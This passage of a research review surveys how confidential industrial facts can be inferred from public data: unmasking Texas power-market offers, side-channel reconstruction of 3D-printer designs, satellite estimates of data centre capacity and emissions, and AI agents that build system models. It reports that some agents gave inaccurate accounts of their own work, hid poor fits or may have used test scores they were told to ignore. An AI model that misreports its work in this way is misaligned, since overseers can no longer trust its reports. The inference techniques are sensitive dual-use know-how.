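The program's top guess was right for about 92 of the 366 units in 2025, or 25%. Random guessing would have done far worse. In one case that the study follows in detail, 70 plants were plausible candidates, so a random guess would have been right about 1.4% of the time. The program was right about twice as often for large units as for small ones. Its success rate reached 75% for units that burn gas to make steam, but was only 6% for wind farms and 11% for solar farms, which the federal records describe in less detail.

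Incomplete data explains about 70% of the drop in the success rate from 2025 to 2026, so the lower figures do not mean that masking had improved. The federal government releases its full survey of plant output only after the year ends, and the partial version available for 2026 covered 530 Texas plants instead of 1,021. When Ravi cut the 2025 data down to match, that year's success rate fell from 25% to 18%. Someone who waited for the full 2026 survey could therefore expect to regain most of the lost success rate.

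An attacker who named a plant for every code in 2025 would have been wrong three times out of four, and without ground truth could not have confirmed which guesses were right. However, the program also reports how far its best guess is ahead of the next best, and guesses with a wide gap were right much more often than average. An attacker who wanted to expose any few owners could keep only those guesses, and each correct one would link an owner's name to a whole year of offers.

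The program was a conventional machine-learning classifier, not a language model. It used boosted trees, a standard method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Ravi trained it on the 2024 records, using the correct answers, and then applied it unchanged to the later years. A much cruder method, which added up a few measures of similarity with fixed weights, placed 18% of the 2025 units correctly. The classifier raised this to 22%, and a further stage that looked for units at the same plant raised it to 25%. That last gain was small enough to be chance and did not recur in 2026.

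Most of the success therefore came from combining the right public records, and the more sophisticated statistics added relatively little. This matters for AI uplift because a language model could plausibly help a novice find and interpret records. The study did not test this, and shows only that a specialist can match the records with ordinary tools.

The method is also untested on PJM's own data. Ravi did not try to match any PJM units, and could not have scored the result without their names. The study does show that PJM publishes all the information the method uses, and that its fossil-fuel units are nearly as easy to tell apart in federal records as those in Texas. Ravi therefore expects a similar success rate for PJM's fossil-fuel units. But the classifier learned from a year of data for which the names were available, and PJM never releases such data. An attacker might train on the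 Texas data instead, but nobody has reported whether that works.

The physical facts used to make the matches were already public, and the confidential fact was the link between a plant and its offers. Ravi expects the same weakness wherever one data release hides the name of a physical asset and another lists the asset's properties by name. Factories may be better protected because no national register describes their equipment the way federal records describe power plants, although large industrial consumers also take part in electricity markets by selling the right to interrupt their supply.

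### Why exact totals leak

If removing names does not reliably hide a unit, an operator could publish only totals, and companies might not miss the detail much. In *Evaluating the Role of Information Disclosure on Bidding Behavior*, Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to find out which published information Alberta's companies relied on when bidding. According to Ravi's summary, aggregate information predicted the bids, and information about specific companies added little.

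But an exact total can give away its parts. Suppose the units in a group together offer 1,000 megawatts, and someone knows that all but one of them offer 940. The remaining unit must be offering 60:

1,000 − 940 = 60

Adding more units to the group does not protect a unit's offers if the attacker knows all the others. Some privacy rules still rely on group size. Colorado, for example, has let utilities release a total of customers' energy data if it covers at least 15 customers and none accounts for more than 15% of it. The Texas totals for the two main kinds of gas plant would have passed that test on every day of 2025, typically with more than 60 units in each. An attacker who knew all the other offers could still recover the last unit's offers exactly.

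Few people know every other offer, and a modest error in what they know can cause a large error in the answer. If the 940 were an estimate that could be off by 5% either way, the missing unit could be offering anything from 13 to 107 megawatts. To test how much protection this gives in practice, Ravi calculated exact daily totals for groups of Texas units that use similar technology, and simulated attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Ravi scored the attackers by the correlation between each unit's estimated and true price profiles. A correlation of 1 means the estimates follow the truth perfectly, and 0 means they do not follow it at all.

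The least informed attacker knew when the target unit was out of service but knew nothing about other units' offers. If a total falls from 1,000 megawatts to 940 when a unit stops, and the other units have barely changed, the missing 60 probably belonged to that unit. This attacker reached a correlation of 0.77 in 2025, but only 0.32 for fossil-fuel and nuclear units, which means explaining about a tenth of the variation between units.

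A few unusual units account for the gap. Most renewable and hydroelectric units offer almost nothing at $250 or above, but seven of those in the test offered at least half their capacity at those prices. An estimate that separates these seven from the rest can have a high correlation even if it captures little of how the others differ. In 2026 only four units offered that much at those prices, and the overall correlation fell to 0.43.

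The 0.77 figure also depends on outage data that isn't all public. Federal data shows when fossil-fuel units were out of service, but not when renewable and hydroelectric units were. Those units matter most, so an attacker would need another source for them. With federal data alone, 0.32 is more realistic.

Knowing more about the other units helped, but not always. An attacker who knew 75% of the other capacity in a group reached 0.94, and one who knew 90% reached 0.99. But when Ravi gave an attacker the actual offers of the three largest market participants, typically about two-thirds of the other capacity, the attacker did no better than the outsider. Those offers hardly changed between days when the target was running and days when it was not, so they had not confused the outsider in the first place. To do better, the attacker would have needed to know about the units whose offers did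 change.

These totals were more detailed than those operators publish today, which usually cover a whole market or a large region. The outsider should do worse with coarser totals, because more units add more unrelated variation, but the study did not measure by how much. Coarser totals also do not protect against someone who knows all the other terms in the sum, so Ravi proposes adding random noise to the published figures.

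### Inferring topology and costs from prices

An operator would have to publish prices even if it published no offers, and prices can reveal information about the grid. Many markets set a different price at each point of the network. Suppose a station in the west sells power at $20, a station in the east sells it at $50, and the line between them can carry 100 megawatts. If the east needs 80 megawatts, all of it can come from the west, and the price is $20 in both places (ignoring transmission losses). If the east needs 150, the line carries its full 100, the eastern station supplies the other 50, and the price there rises to $50. In a larger network, one full line changes prices at many points by different amounts, which depend on how the points connect.

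In *Grid Topology Identification using Electricity Prices*, Kekatos, Giannakis and Baldick (2013) asked whether someone could infer a grid's topology from electricity prices. They simulated one day of prices on a standard test network with 14 connection points, assuming that the topology stayed the same all day and that only a few lines ever reached capacity. They called the result encouraging and showed a picture of the recovered network beside the true one, but gave no error rate.

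Kekatos, Giannakis and Baldick (2014), in *Online Energy Price Matrix Factorization for Power Grid Topology Tracking*, moved to a test network with 30 points and 41 lines. The prices were still simulated but now reflected real demand data. The method recovered an approximate map of the connections, assuming the analyst already knew the average number of connections per point. When two lines were swapped for two others during a simulated month, the method detected the change, but it had wrongly shown one of the new lines as in service before the swap.

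The 2014 paper does not report how many of the 41 lines the method got right. The method could recover the lines' electrical properties only relative to one another, because scaling them all by the same factor would produce the same prices. Kekatos and colleagues left the wider question of identifiability for later research. Identifiability probably depends heavily on how often lines reach capacity, and only three of the 41 did on the day used for the main test.

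More recent work has turned from the network to the power stations. Wang and Srikantha (2025), in *Generator Cost Coefficients Inference Attack via Exploitation of Locational Marginal Prices*, tried to recover how much it costs each generator to produce electricity. They used a common formula for the hourly cost of producing P megawatts:

cost = a·P² + b·P + c

Here c is a fixed cost, and a and b determine how the cost rises with output. If a is 0.05 and b is 20, one more megawatt costs about $30 an hour when the generator produces 100 megawatts and about $40 when it produces 200. A competitor who knew these numbers could predict the generator's offers.

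When the attacker knew the price and output at every generator, the method recovered both a and b on simulated networks with 14, 30 and 118 points, assuming no line was at capacity. The estimates were almost exact on the 30-point network. On the 14-point network, the typical error in a was about 0.02, which is small compared with the largest true value, 0.25, but twice the smallest, 0.01. The method could also recover some generators' output limits, but only if the data included times when they were running at those limits.

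Operators often publish total output instead of each generator's output. With only the total and the prices, Wang and Srikantha recovered a but not b, and only on the two smaller networks. The errors were tiny, but the method assumed that no line or generator was at its limit. In the data for the 118-point network, at least one was at its limit at every moment. One of the conditions that guarantee a correct answer also depends on the costs the attacker is trying to find, so an outsider could not fully check it.

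The test conditions were far from those of a real grid. The largest test network had 54 generators, while more than a thousand units offer power on an average day in ERCOT alone. The simulated prices also came from much the same equations that the methods assume, so a close fit is unsurprising. Prices reveal the most about topology when lines are at capacity, whereas the cost methods assume that no lines are. A real market moves between these conditions, and an outsider would have to work out which applied at each moment.

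The cost methods also assume that prices reflect what electricity costs to produce. Brown and colleagues put the running cost of even Alberta's most expensive generators below $100 per megawatt-hour, yet companies there regularly offered power at more than $900. The same calculation applied to such prices would at best recover the companies' offer prices rather than their costs.

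## Tests on machine emissions and satellite images

Machines give off sound, vibration and heat as they work, and researchers have used recordings of such emissions to reconstruct the designs of 3D-printed parts. Outside analysts use satellite images to estimate how much power a data centre's computers can use, or how much carbon dioxide a power station emits.

The printer experiments are much easier to check than the satellite studies, because a researcher who prints a gear already has the design file and can compare every part of the reconstruction with it. An analyst who uses satellite images to study a data centre may wait months for the owner to disclose a figure, and the owner may never disclose one.

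### Why machines emit information

The energy a machine uses varies with its task. An electric motor draws a varying current, vibrates at a rate that depends on its speed, and produces a changing magnetic field. If each action produces a distinctive pattern in these signals, someone who records them can infer the action.

Suppose a motor hums at one pitch when it moves a part at 10 millimetres a second and at a lower pitch when it moves the part at 5. If a recording contains three seconds of the high pitch and one second of the low pitch, the part travelled 35 millimetres. But if the motor sounds the same in both directions, nobody can tell from the recording whether the part went left or right.

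This kind of inference became well known in cryptography. A smart card's chip can use slightly different amounts of power depending on the secret key it is processing, and researchers have recovered keys from those differences. One influential technique combines many recordings of the same computation so that random noise averages out and the differences caused by the key remain.

Researchers later applied the idea to manufacturing. *Turning Hearsay into Discovery* (Dolgavin, Gatlin and colleagues, 2025) traces the work on 3D printers from a warning in 2014 to a demonstration in 2016. In that demonstration, Al Faruque and colleagues recorded the sound of a desktop printer tracing the outline of a key. Their system correctly identified the printer's direction of movement 78% of the time and misjudged distances by about 18% on average. By 2021, another team had reconstructed ten designs with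 a spatial accuracy above 99% by measuring the power use of a desktop printer's individual motors.

### Experiments on desktop printers

A typical desktop 3D printer melts a plastic thread and deposits it in layers through a moving nozzle. Software turns the design into thousands of commands that set the nozzle's path, its speed and the amount of plastic it releases. Anyone who recovers the commands can print a copy without the design file.

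Two ordinary smartphones near a 3D printer may be enough to recover most of its commands. In *A Non-Line-of-Sight, Multi-Modality-based Side-Channel IP Theft Attack*, Jamarani, Afroze and colleagues (2026) recorded a printer's sound and magnetic field while it made a key-shaped object. A neural network recovered 98.89% of the original commands to within a set tolerance. The average over twelve prints at the same distance was 98.4%, but it fell below 65% at the greatest distance tested. A second printer was running in the same room, but the target was much louder.

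The network was trained on recordings labelled with the correct commands, apparently from the same printer. Jamarani and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy the same model of printer and make the training recordings privately. They also tested another printer of the same brand in a different room and recovered about 98% of the commands for a gear, a set of turbine blades and a wrench. However, they repeated their data collection there, so the test does not clearly show that a network trained on one printer works on another.

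Video can also reveal a 3D printer's commands. In *One Video to Steal Them All*, Chattopadhyay, Ceschin and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker had footage from the kind of camera operators install to watch for failed prints. They trained their system on recordings of known prints and tested it on 16 simple objects, such as gears and keys. The recovered commands were on average 90.87% similar to the originals, and the team used one set to print a working padlock key.

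They calculated the amount of plastic at each step from the distance the nozzle had moved, using known settings for the printer. If the owner had secretly increased the flow of plastic by 5%, the calculation would still have given the standard amount. The copied key could still work, because whether a key works depends mostly on its shape.

The smartphone study counted matching commands, while the video study compared the paths that the nozzle followed, so 98.89% does not mean that the phones did better than the camera. Path comparisons also depend heavily on the measure used. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that a standard distance measure could give a 46% difference between two identical objects when one was rotated on the printing plate.

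In *Side-Channel Attacks Survive Noise Cancellation in 3D Printers*, Yocam, Flack and colleagues (2026) tried the easier task of identifying which of 12 known objects a printer was making. They analysed 144 public recordings from two desktop printers with a built-in feature that reduces motor noise. Random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

| Information used | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
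| 30 seconds of sound | 11.1% |
| 60 seconds of sound | 27.1% |
| Eight 30-second samples of sound from across the print | 40.3% |
| Length of the recording alone | 63.9% |

The 30-second result could easily be chance, but the longer samples show that some information remains after noise reduction. Users could not turn off noise reduction on either printer, so the study could not measure how much information it removes.

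The length of the recording was a better clue than any sound or vibration. The longest print took almost 100 times as long as the shortest, so knowing when a job started and finished was often enough to identify the object. This clue would be much weaker for a set of similar-sized parts. Vibration carried some information of its own. When the team compared only objects with long print times, using recordings of equal length, they identified 46% correctly from vibration, against 25% for guessing. But adding vibration to print time did not identify objects any better than print time alone.

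None of the nine earlier studies that Yocam and colleagues reviewed had controlled for print time. This criticism applies mainly to studies that pick an object from a list, because their systems may be identifying objects partly by how long they take to print. Print time cannot explain the smartphone result, because the tens of thousands of movements that make up a print cannot be worked out from its duration alone.

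The vibration results also depended on which machine a system learned from. Systems using vibration identified 36% of the objects on one printer, but their results on the other were indistinguishable from chance. A system trained on either printer did no better than chance when tested on the other, although the same company made both.

### An industrial printer

Desktop printers make few valuable parts. Companies that need an aircraft component or a medical implant often send the design to one of more than 2,000 firms that print parts for others. To prevent copying, the customer can encrypt the file or stream it directly to the machine. Dolgavin and colleagues asked whether the printing firm could still recover the design from the machine's power use.

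The researchers tested one industrial 3D printer, which spreads plastic powder in thin layers and fuses each layer with a laser. They chose plastic partly because metal powders can catch fire. They did not test a metal printer, but they argue that the result should carry over because metal printers have the same kinds of moving parts.

The team printed a gear once and a standard test specimen three times. They scored the reconstructions by dividing each design into small cubes called voxels and counting how many were correct, missing or extra in the reconstruction. The table gives each count as a percentage of the voxels in the original design.

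| Reconstruction | Correctly recovered (true positives) | Missed (false negatives) | Wrongly added (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear, one print | 90.3% | 9.7% | 36.8% |
| Specimen, each print separately | 75.5–79.3% | 20.7–24.5% | 7.9–9.4% |
| Specimen, three prints combined | 80.8% | 19.2% | 7.0% |

The gear reconstruction included 267,266 of the design's 296,018 voxels (90.3%), but it also included 108,901 voxels that should have been empty, so about 29% of the reconstructed gear was wrong. The same calculation gives 8% for the combined specimen. The paper's abstract quotes the best figure for each measure, taking false positives from the combined specimen and the other two figures from the gear, so no single reconstruction did that well on all three.

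Combining recordings of the three prints of the specimen improved every measure, much as it helped the cryptographers. An order for hundreds of identical parts would provide far more recordings to combine, but nobody has tested how much more that would improve the results.

Dolgavin and colleagues already knew the designs of the two objects and used details such as the gear's roundness and the specimen's circular cross-section to correct the reconstructions. They also took the correct proportions from the original design files. A dishonest printing firm could get the proportions by measuring the finished part, but the method for filling gaps also depended on the object's shape, and Dolgavin and colleagues say that it does not generalise. A fairer test would fix the method first and then apply it to a part the analysts had never seen.

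The team also had to open the machine and connect instruments to its components. This requires the access of an owner or maintenance technician, which a visitor with a phone would not have. The team published their data but withheld their code because they considered the attack too powerful.

### Shape and recipe

These experiments recovered shapes, movements or the identity of a known object. A process recipe also includes settings that may not affect a part's shape, such as nozzle temperature or laser power. Two parts can look identical but differ in strength because the manufacturer made them at different temperatures.

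The printer's command file often contains temperature settings, but the smartphone study reconstructed only movement and the release of plastic. Motor sounds depend mainly on how the motors move, so a print at 200 degrees would probably sound about the same as one at 220. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, earlier work combined several kinds of emission to recover settings such as printing speed, layer thickness and the pattern inside the part. These settings are closer to a recipe, but they still concern where and how fast the nozzle moves.

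The evidence that power recordings can reveal an industrial printer's recipe is only suggestive, because no one has measured how accurately a recipe can be recovered this way. Dolgavin and colleagues say that makers of metal printers closely guard their recipes, or combinations of settings, and that the recordings contain enough information to work out some of the most important settings. They could see the laser's power level and scanning pattern in their data, but they did not estimate either one and compare it with the true value. Their reconstruction used only whether the laser was on or off.

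The high scores have limited meaning for trade secrets because any buyer can lawfully measure a part's outer shape once a company sells it. A printing firm that holds the finished part can do the same. Emissions add most when they reveal what the part does not, such as its internal structure or the settings that made it strong.

None of the studies tested whether a language model would help a novice. In the smartphone, video and noise studies, the researchers trained specialised machine-learning systems, and in the industrial study they wrote a program for the purpose. A general-purpose model might help someone write similar software, but anyone reproducing the trained systems would also need labelled recordings of a similar machine.

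### Detecting sabotage

A printer's owner can use the same emissions to detect tampering. Someone who alters a design file could weaken a part without visibly changing it, and the part might later fail inside a vehicle or an engine. An owner who has recorded the sound and power use of a correct print can compare later prints with that recording and investigate any that differ. Several research teams have shown that this can work on desktop printers.

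The owner's task is easier than the outsider's because the owner has the design file, can record as many correct prints as necessary, and only needs to detect that something has changed. A reconstruction method that adds 37% more material would produce a poor copy of a gear, but if it adds nearly the same material every time, the owner could still notice a new difference.

Dolgavin and colleagues expect the approach to work on industrial printers as well. An owner might also compare a reconstruction with the intended design to find where in the part the change occurred. The researchers have not yet tested this.

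### Estimating the capacity of data centres

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that this equipment is hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how much power the computers at a site can use, and publishes the results. It often uses AI tools to find the permits, though its staff still do some of the searching by hand.

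Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts.

Few sites are available to check Epoch's estimates of cooling capacity. The estimates were almost exactly right at the two sites where Epoch obtained the actual capacity. At other sites it had only indirect reference figures, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, and its model's estimates were 77% to 118% of those figures. But the errors were larger before Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference figures. The range therefore shows how well the model fits sites Epoch already knew about, and errors at new sites could be larger.

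A mistake in interpretation can affect an estimate more than the formula does. Epoch once calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that it had misidentified the cooling equipment. A 30% error would have looked plausible and might have gone unnoticed. Where possible, Epoch reduces this risk by comparing several sources. For one large site, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

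A stock-market filing later provided a better check. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the cooling equipment visible at a SpaceX data centre in September 2025 could support 200 megawatts. SpaceX's filing, made public in 2026, gave about 210 megawatts of "compute power" for the first group of chips at the site, about 5% more. Epoch believes that SpaceX's figure covers only the servers and puts the total for all computing equipment at 239 megawatts. If so, the 200-megawatt estimate was about 16% too low, though SpaceX may have added more cooling before the chips started running in October. The comparison is not a blind test, because Epoch revised its page after the filing appeared.

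Outside estimates let the public check what companies say about themselves. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk announced in January 2026 that the site had reached one gigawatt, although Epoch AI's images showed enough cooling for only 350 megawatts. Epoch now estimates that the computing equipment could use 239 megawatts in January and 946 megawatts by June. A difference that large matters to investors, electricity planners and governments.

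Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch ranks an Amazon site as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis, a research company, ranks it fourth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells access to its model, whereas Epoch publishes its method, which makes Epoch's errors easier for others to find.

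Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Some buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model does not apply to them. Even a perfect estimate of power would not show which company is using the chips, and the owners often keep that secret.

### Estimating emissions from power stations

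Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and non-profit organisations, publishes estimates of greenhouse gas emissions from individual sites around the world. Its monthly figures for facilities cover 74% of the emissions that people cause, according to Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025), in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*. The basic calculation for a power station is:

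emissions = maximum output × share of that output actually used × emissions per unit of electricity

A power plant's maximum output is often public, so the hard part is usually finding out how hard the plant is running. For some plants, machine-learning models estimate this from satellite images of the water vapour they release. According to Climate TRACE, the models are trained on plants with measured data, then used to make estimates for similar plants without it. The method needs fairly clear skies. In *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, most of the plants in the validation data burned mainly coal.

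For the other plants, Climate TRACE has used a national average for each type of fuel. Suppose a coal plant can produce 100 megawatts and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If coal plants in its country run at 50% of their maximum on average, the estimate is 438,000 tonnes a year. If this plant runs at only 10%, it emits 87,600 tonnes, and the estimate is five times too high.

*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compared Climate Trace's estimates of 2019 CO2 emissions from 1,791 US power plants with a separate database built mainly from federal emissions and fuel records.

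| Climate TRACE method | Plants | Average difference | Standard deviation | Within 20% of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and satellite images | 65 | −1.1% | 46.4% | 28 plants (43%) |
| National averages | 1,726 | −50.0% | 117.7% | 151 plants (9%) |

They divided each difference by the average of the two figures, so −50% means that Climate TRACE's estimate was 60% of the reference value. The satellite method's average difference was near zero because high and low errors largely cancelled out. More than half of its 65 estimates for individual plants were off by more than 20%. Its estimate of those plants' total emissions was only 5.8% below the reference, so the method was much more accurate for the group than for individual plants.

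The satellite method did far better than the national averages, but the comparison was not quite fair. Climate TRACE used the satellite method mostly for the largest emitters, and both methods matched the reference data better for larger plants. The reference data is also uncertain by about 15%, according to Northern Arizona University's *NAU scientist raises questions about Al Gore-founded global climate pollution database*. The power-plant models were trained on data from facilities in the United States, Europe and Australia, according to Lancellotti and colleagues. Accuracy in the United States may therefore overstate how well the models work in countries that publish no plant data, where outside estimates are most useful.

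Climate TRACE has updated its data since the period that Gurney and colleagues studied, and now gives a confidence rating with each estimate. Lancellotti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always check accuracy directly because few sites have measured emissions. Where measurements are missing, they compare their figures with other datasets, which may also contain errors.

Even rough estimates can be useful when the alternative is very old data or none. Iran and Algeria last submitted emissions inventories to the United Nations for 2000, and Qatar for 2007, whereas Climate TRACE publishes figures about two months after the emissions occur. It has also reported emissions more than three times as high as the figures several companies disclosed. A gap that large is a good reason to examine a company's figures, but if the estimate uses a national average, the company may be right.

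## Experiments with AI that builds models from operating data

In the studies of electricity markets, 3D printers and satellite images, specialists chose the method and wrote most of the software. Control engineers are now testing whether AI can do this work instead. They give an AI system the operating record of a machine or simulated plant, then measure how well the model it builds predicts what the machine or plant does next.

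Most of the experiments follow one of two designs. In one, a neural network trains on a huge number of simulated systems and can then predict the behavior of a new system from a sample of its operating data, without being fitted to it separately. In the other, a language model proposes equations, and ordinary software fits their parameters to the data and scores the result. Both designs generally assume that the user has the kind of operating data the system's owner would have.

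### A network trained on simulated systems

To predict the temperature of the heated tank, an engineer would normally choose an equation, fit a and b, and run the equation forward. The network built by Rufolo and colleagues would make the prediction without such an equation. It would take a stretch of past heater powers and temperatures, plus the heater powers for the period to be predicted, and output a temperature for each moment with a margin of uncertainty.

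The researchers trained the network on randomly generated systems, each made of two linear stages with a nonlinear response between them. On one graphics card, training took 28 hours for a version that takes in 400 past readings at once and 50 hours for a version that takes in 16,000. They then tested the network, without further training, on public records from real laboratory equipment. The table gives typical prediction errors (root mean squared errors).

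| Equipment | Pre-trained network | Best neural network fitted to that equipment | Simple linear model fitted to that equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic circuit | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0434 |
| Two connected water tanks | 0.429 | 0.421 | 0.697 |
| Coupled motors, first record | 0.068 | 0.062 | 0.433 |
| Coupled motors, second record | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.179 |

The pre-trained network was about as accurate as the networks that others had fitted to each system. It produced its predictions in under six seconds, while fitting the other networks took between a minute and a day.

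The model did much worse at predicting a concentration in a simulated chemical reactor from its coolant flow. The reactor did not resemble the training systems, and its coolant flow jumped between two values, whereas the training inputs were sums of smooth waves. The error was 1.249, on a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1. Extra training with inputs that jumped between two values reduced the error to 0.242, and extra training on simulated reactors reduced it to 0.115, close to the noise level of 0.1.

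An owner could easily arrange that extra training because they know how the plant's inputs behave and probably have a simulator. An outsider might find a textbook simulator of a similar reactor but would still need the record of coolant flows. Even with that record, the network would give the outsider a forecast, not an estimate of a confidential parameter.

### Language models that propose equations

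A language model that proposes equations produces something closer to a confidential parameter. For the tank, it might propose that the next temperature is C₁·y + C₂·u, with the two constants left blank. Fitting software finds their values and measures the error, and the language model is then given the best attempts so far and suggests improvements. Conventional software does the arithmetic because language models are unreliable at it.

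*LLM-ODE* (Ziaei Bideh and Gryak, 2026) tested this idea on 91 simulated systems with one to four changing quantities. Each system's record included all of those quantities, and no system had an outside input like the heater. The researchers removed names and descriptions from the prompts so that the language models could not simply recall a famous equation.

The experiments compared three language models with two established programs, PySR and SINDy. PySR makes random changes to equations and keeps the ones that work, while SINDy picks a few terms from a fixed list. The table shows the number of systems for which each method predicted a new run with a squared error below 0.1% of the normal variation.

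| Changing quantities | Systems | Three language models | PySR | SINDy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 16–18 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 28 | 7–10 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 22 | 0–4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 18 | 1–3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 91 | 29–32 | 25 | 29 |

The best language model succeeded on 32 systems, only three more than SINDy, and all the methods failed on most systems with three or four quantities. At several accuracy levels, the language models found more systems in 50 rounds than PySR found in 200, although each of their rounds took longer. All three language models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better.

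*LLM-DMD* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger gain. It used a language model to find equations for generators on a simulated power network, a standard test case with 39 connection points and ten generators. The equations had to reproduce how each generator responds in the ten seconds after a sudden fault. The average error was 0.22%, compared with 4.72% for SINDy with the correct list of variables.

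However, the researchers supplied data that an outsider would struggle to get, including three voltages inside each generator that grid instruments do not measure directly. When progress stalled, the language model could also list other quantities it needed, and the researchers' framework added them to the data.

These additions greatly improved the results in the example that Shen and colleagues describe in detail. The score was the negative of the mean squared error, so a perfect model would score zero. It stayed at about −1.5 with the initial data, rose to about −1.2 when two inputs became available, and approached zero only after the data also included the generator's currents and electrical power. The paper describes the operator's remaining effort as "limited to data provision", but for an outsider, obtaining the data would be most of the difficulty.

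### Agents that run the whole analysis

Newer systems give the language model more freedom by running it as an agent, which can write and run code over many steps. It can choose a method, try it, look at the errors and switch to another. *ASIA* (Piga and Forgione, 2026) gave an agent plain-English descriptions of two public test problems, along with summaries of earlier research and suggested methods.

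One problem used the same two water tanks as Rufolo and colleagues. After 15 attempts, the agent had a model with an error of 0.298, in line with the best published results and well below the pre-trained network's 0.429 (the studies scored slightly different parts of the record). This model was a neural network, so nobody could read the size of an outlet from it. The agent also tried equations based on the physics of draining tanks, which contain constants for the outlets and the pump, but they predicted less accurately.

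The other problem was to predict the flight of a small drone. After half a second, the agent's model was wrong about the drone's position by 9.6 centimetres on average, compared with 11.2 for the best model in an earlier study. The agent needed only three attempts to match the best result from 30 attempts by random search. Piga and Forgione warn that the program logged the test scores as it ran. They had told the agent not to use those scores, but the scores may have influenced it anyway.

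Derner, Kubalík and Babuška (2026), in *ASPIRE*, prevented this by keeping the test data inaccessible to their agent. They used measurements from a wheeled robot, a weighted disc turning against friction, and a laboratory fermenter filled with water. The agent analysed each system ten times, five with a description and five without. Without a description, the columns had neutral labels such as x₁ and x₂, but the agent still had information identifying the inputs.

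| Average prediction error | Agent with description | Agent without description | Best result from PySR or SINDy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot position (metres) | 0.0430 | 0.0401 | 0.0504 |
| Disc angle (radians) | 0.0417 | 0.0408 | 0.0363 |
| Fermenter pressure (bar) | 0.0232 | 0.0225 | 0.0284 |

The agent beat the standard programs on the robot and the fermenter. On the disc, the differences were smaller than the variation between the agent's runs. Each run cost between $0.96 and $3.38, and the average run took less than half an hour.

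Having a description changed the equations the agent chose but did not make the predictions more accurate. With a description, the agent chose a model based on the system's physics in all 15 runs. Without one, it did so in three of the five robot runs, four of the five disc runs and none of the fermenter runs. The fermenter models built without a description were polynomials with an average of 19 fitted numbers, compared with about six in the physical models. The polynomials predicted the pressure slightly better, but none of their numbers described the valve or the vessel.

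The seven successes without a description suggest that an agent can sometimes recognise the physics behind unlabelled columns, which would help an outsider who had a leaked file of readings but no key to it. But the robot and the disc are simple systems that resemble textbook examples. A file from a working plant might have thousands of columns, with nothing to show which are inputs.

### Accurate predictions from wrong parameters

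*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's parameter estimates with the true values for a machine that pulls a continuous sheet of material over motor-driven rollers. Manufacturers use such machines to make printed sensors and flexible electronics.

Their agent estimated five physical properties with errors of 1.4% to 8.6%. For example, it estimated the radius of the rollers at 38 millimetres, when the true value was 35. The paper reports only simulated tests, although its abstract refers to a laboratory machine, and Li and colleagues leave hardware tests to future work. They also did not compare the agent's estimates with those of an engineer using ordinary fitting software, so the errors do not show whether using the AI was an improvement.

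The researchers helped the agent a great deal by supplying the machine's equations, limits on each property, and records of the motor torques and the sheet's tension and speed. The fitting method also favoured values close to the equipment's specifications.

The torque records were essential. According to the equations in the paper, rollers with twice the radius, four times the inertia and four times the friction would move the sheet in exactly the same way if the motors supplied twice the torque. Someone who knew the tension and speed could not tell the two machines apart unless they also knew the torque or the radius, which might be visible in a photograph.

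Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, show that an agent can get parameters wrong even with good data. They asked 16 language-model agents to build models of four simulated systems and a real magnet. Two agents solved all four simulated tasks in every attempt. Almost half of the agents never produced a model with errors as small as the sensor noise.

One of the simulated systems was a battery powering a motor. An agent's model of this system reproduced the supplied measurements almost as closely as the noise allowed and passed five tests the agent had not seen. The model's values for the motor's torque constant and inertia were within 1% of the truth, but its values for the battery's voltage, resistance and inductance were all too low by a factor of about 1.87. In one test, the modelled motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered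 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is impossible.

The error arose because the agent had fitted a single motor constant as two separate numbers. In this type of motor, the same constant determines both the torque that a given current produces and the voltage that the motor generates as it turns. With two separate numbers, errors in one could cancel errors in the battery's properties and leave the current and speed unchanged, so more measurements of current and speed would not have exposed the mistake.

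Comparing energy in with energy out did expose it, and an outsider could make the same check if they thought of it. But the check only rules out impossible models. The models that passed the behaviour tests had at least eight different structures and gave two physical explanations for how the system loses energy, and the data could not show which explanation was right.

Other failures were easier to spot because the agent delivered a model that did not adequately fit even the data used to fit it. This happened in 39 of the 58 failed runs by the nine language models that had matched the noise level on at least one simulated system. The agent reported the discrepancy in only about half of these 39 runs. When Frochte and Schmidt stated the required accuracy in the task, more of the models passed.

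Derner and colleagues also compared their agent's reports with the record of what it had done. In nine of 30 reports, a claim about how the agent had arrived at its equations did not match that record. An engineer could check such a report against the code, but a novice would be more likely to accept it.

### Designing a controller and discovering one

Companies often keep controller settings confidential, and AI can now design controllers. *AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that starts from a mathematical model of the plant and a written list of requirements, chooses a type of controller, and uses conventional software to tune its settings.

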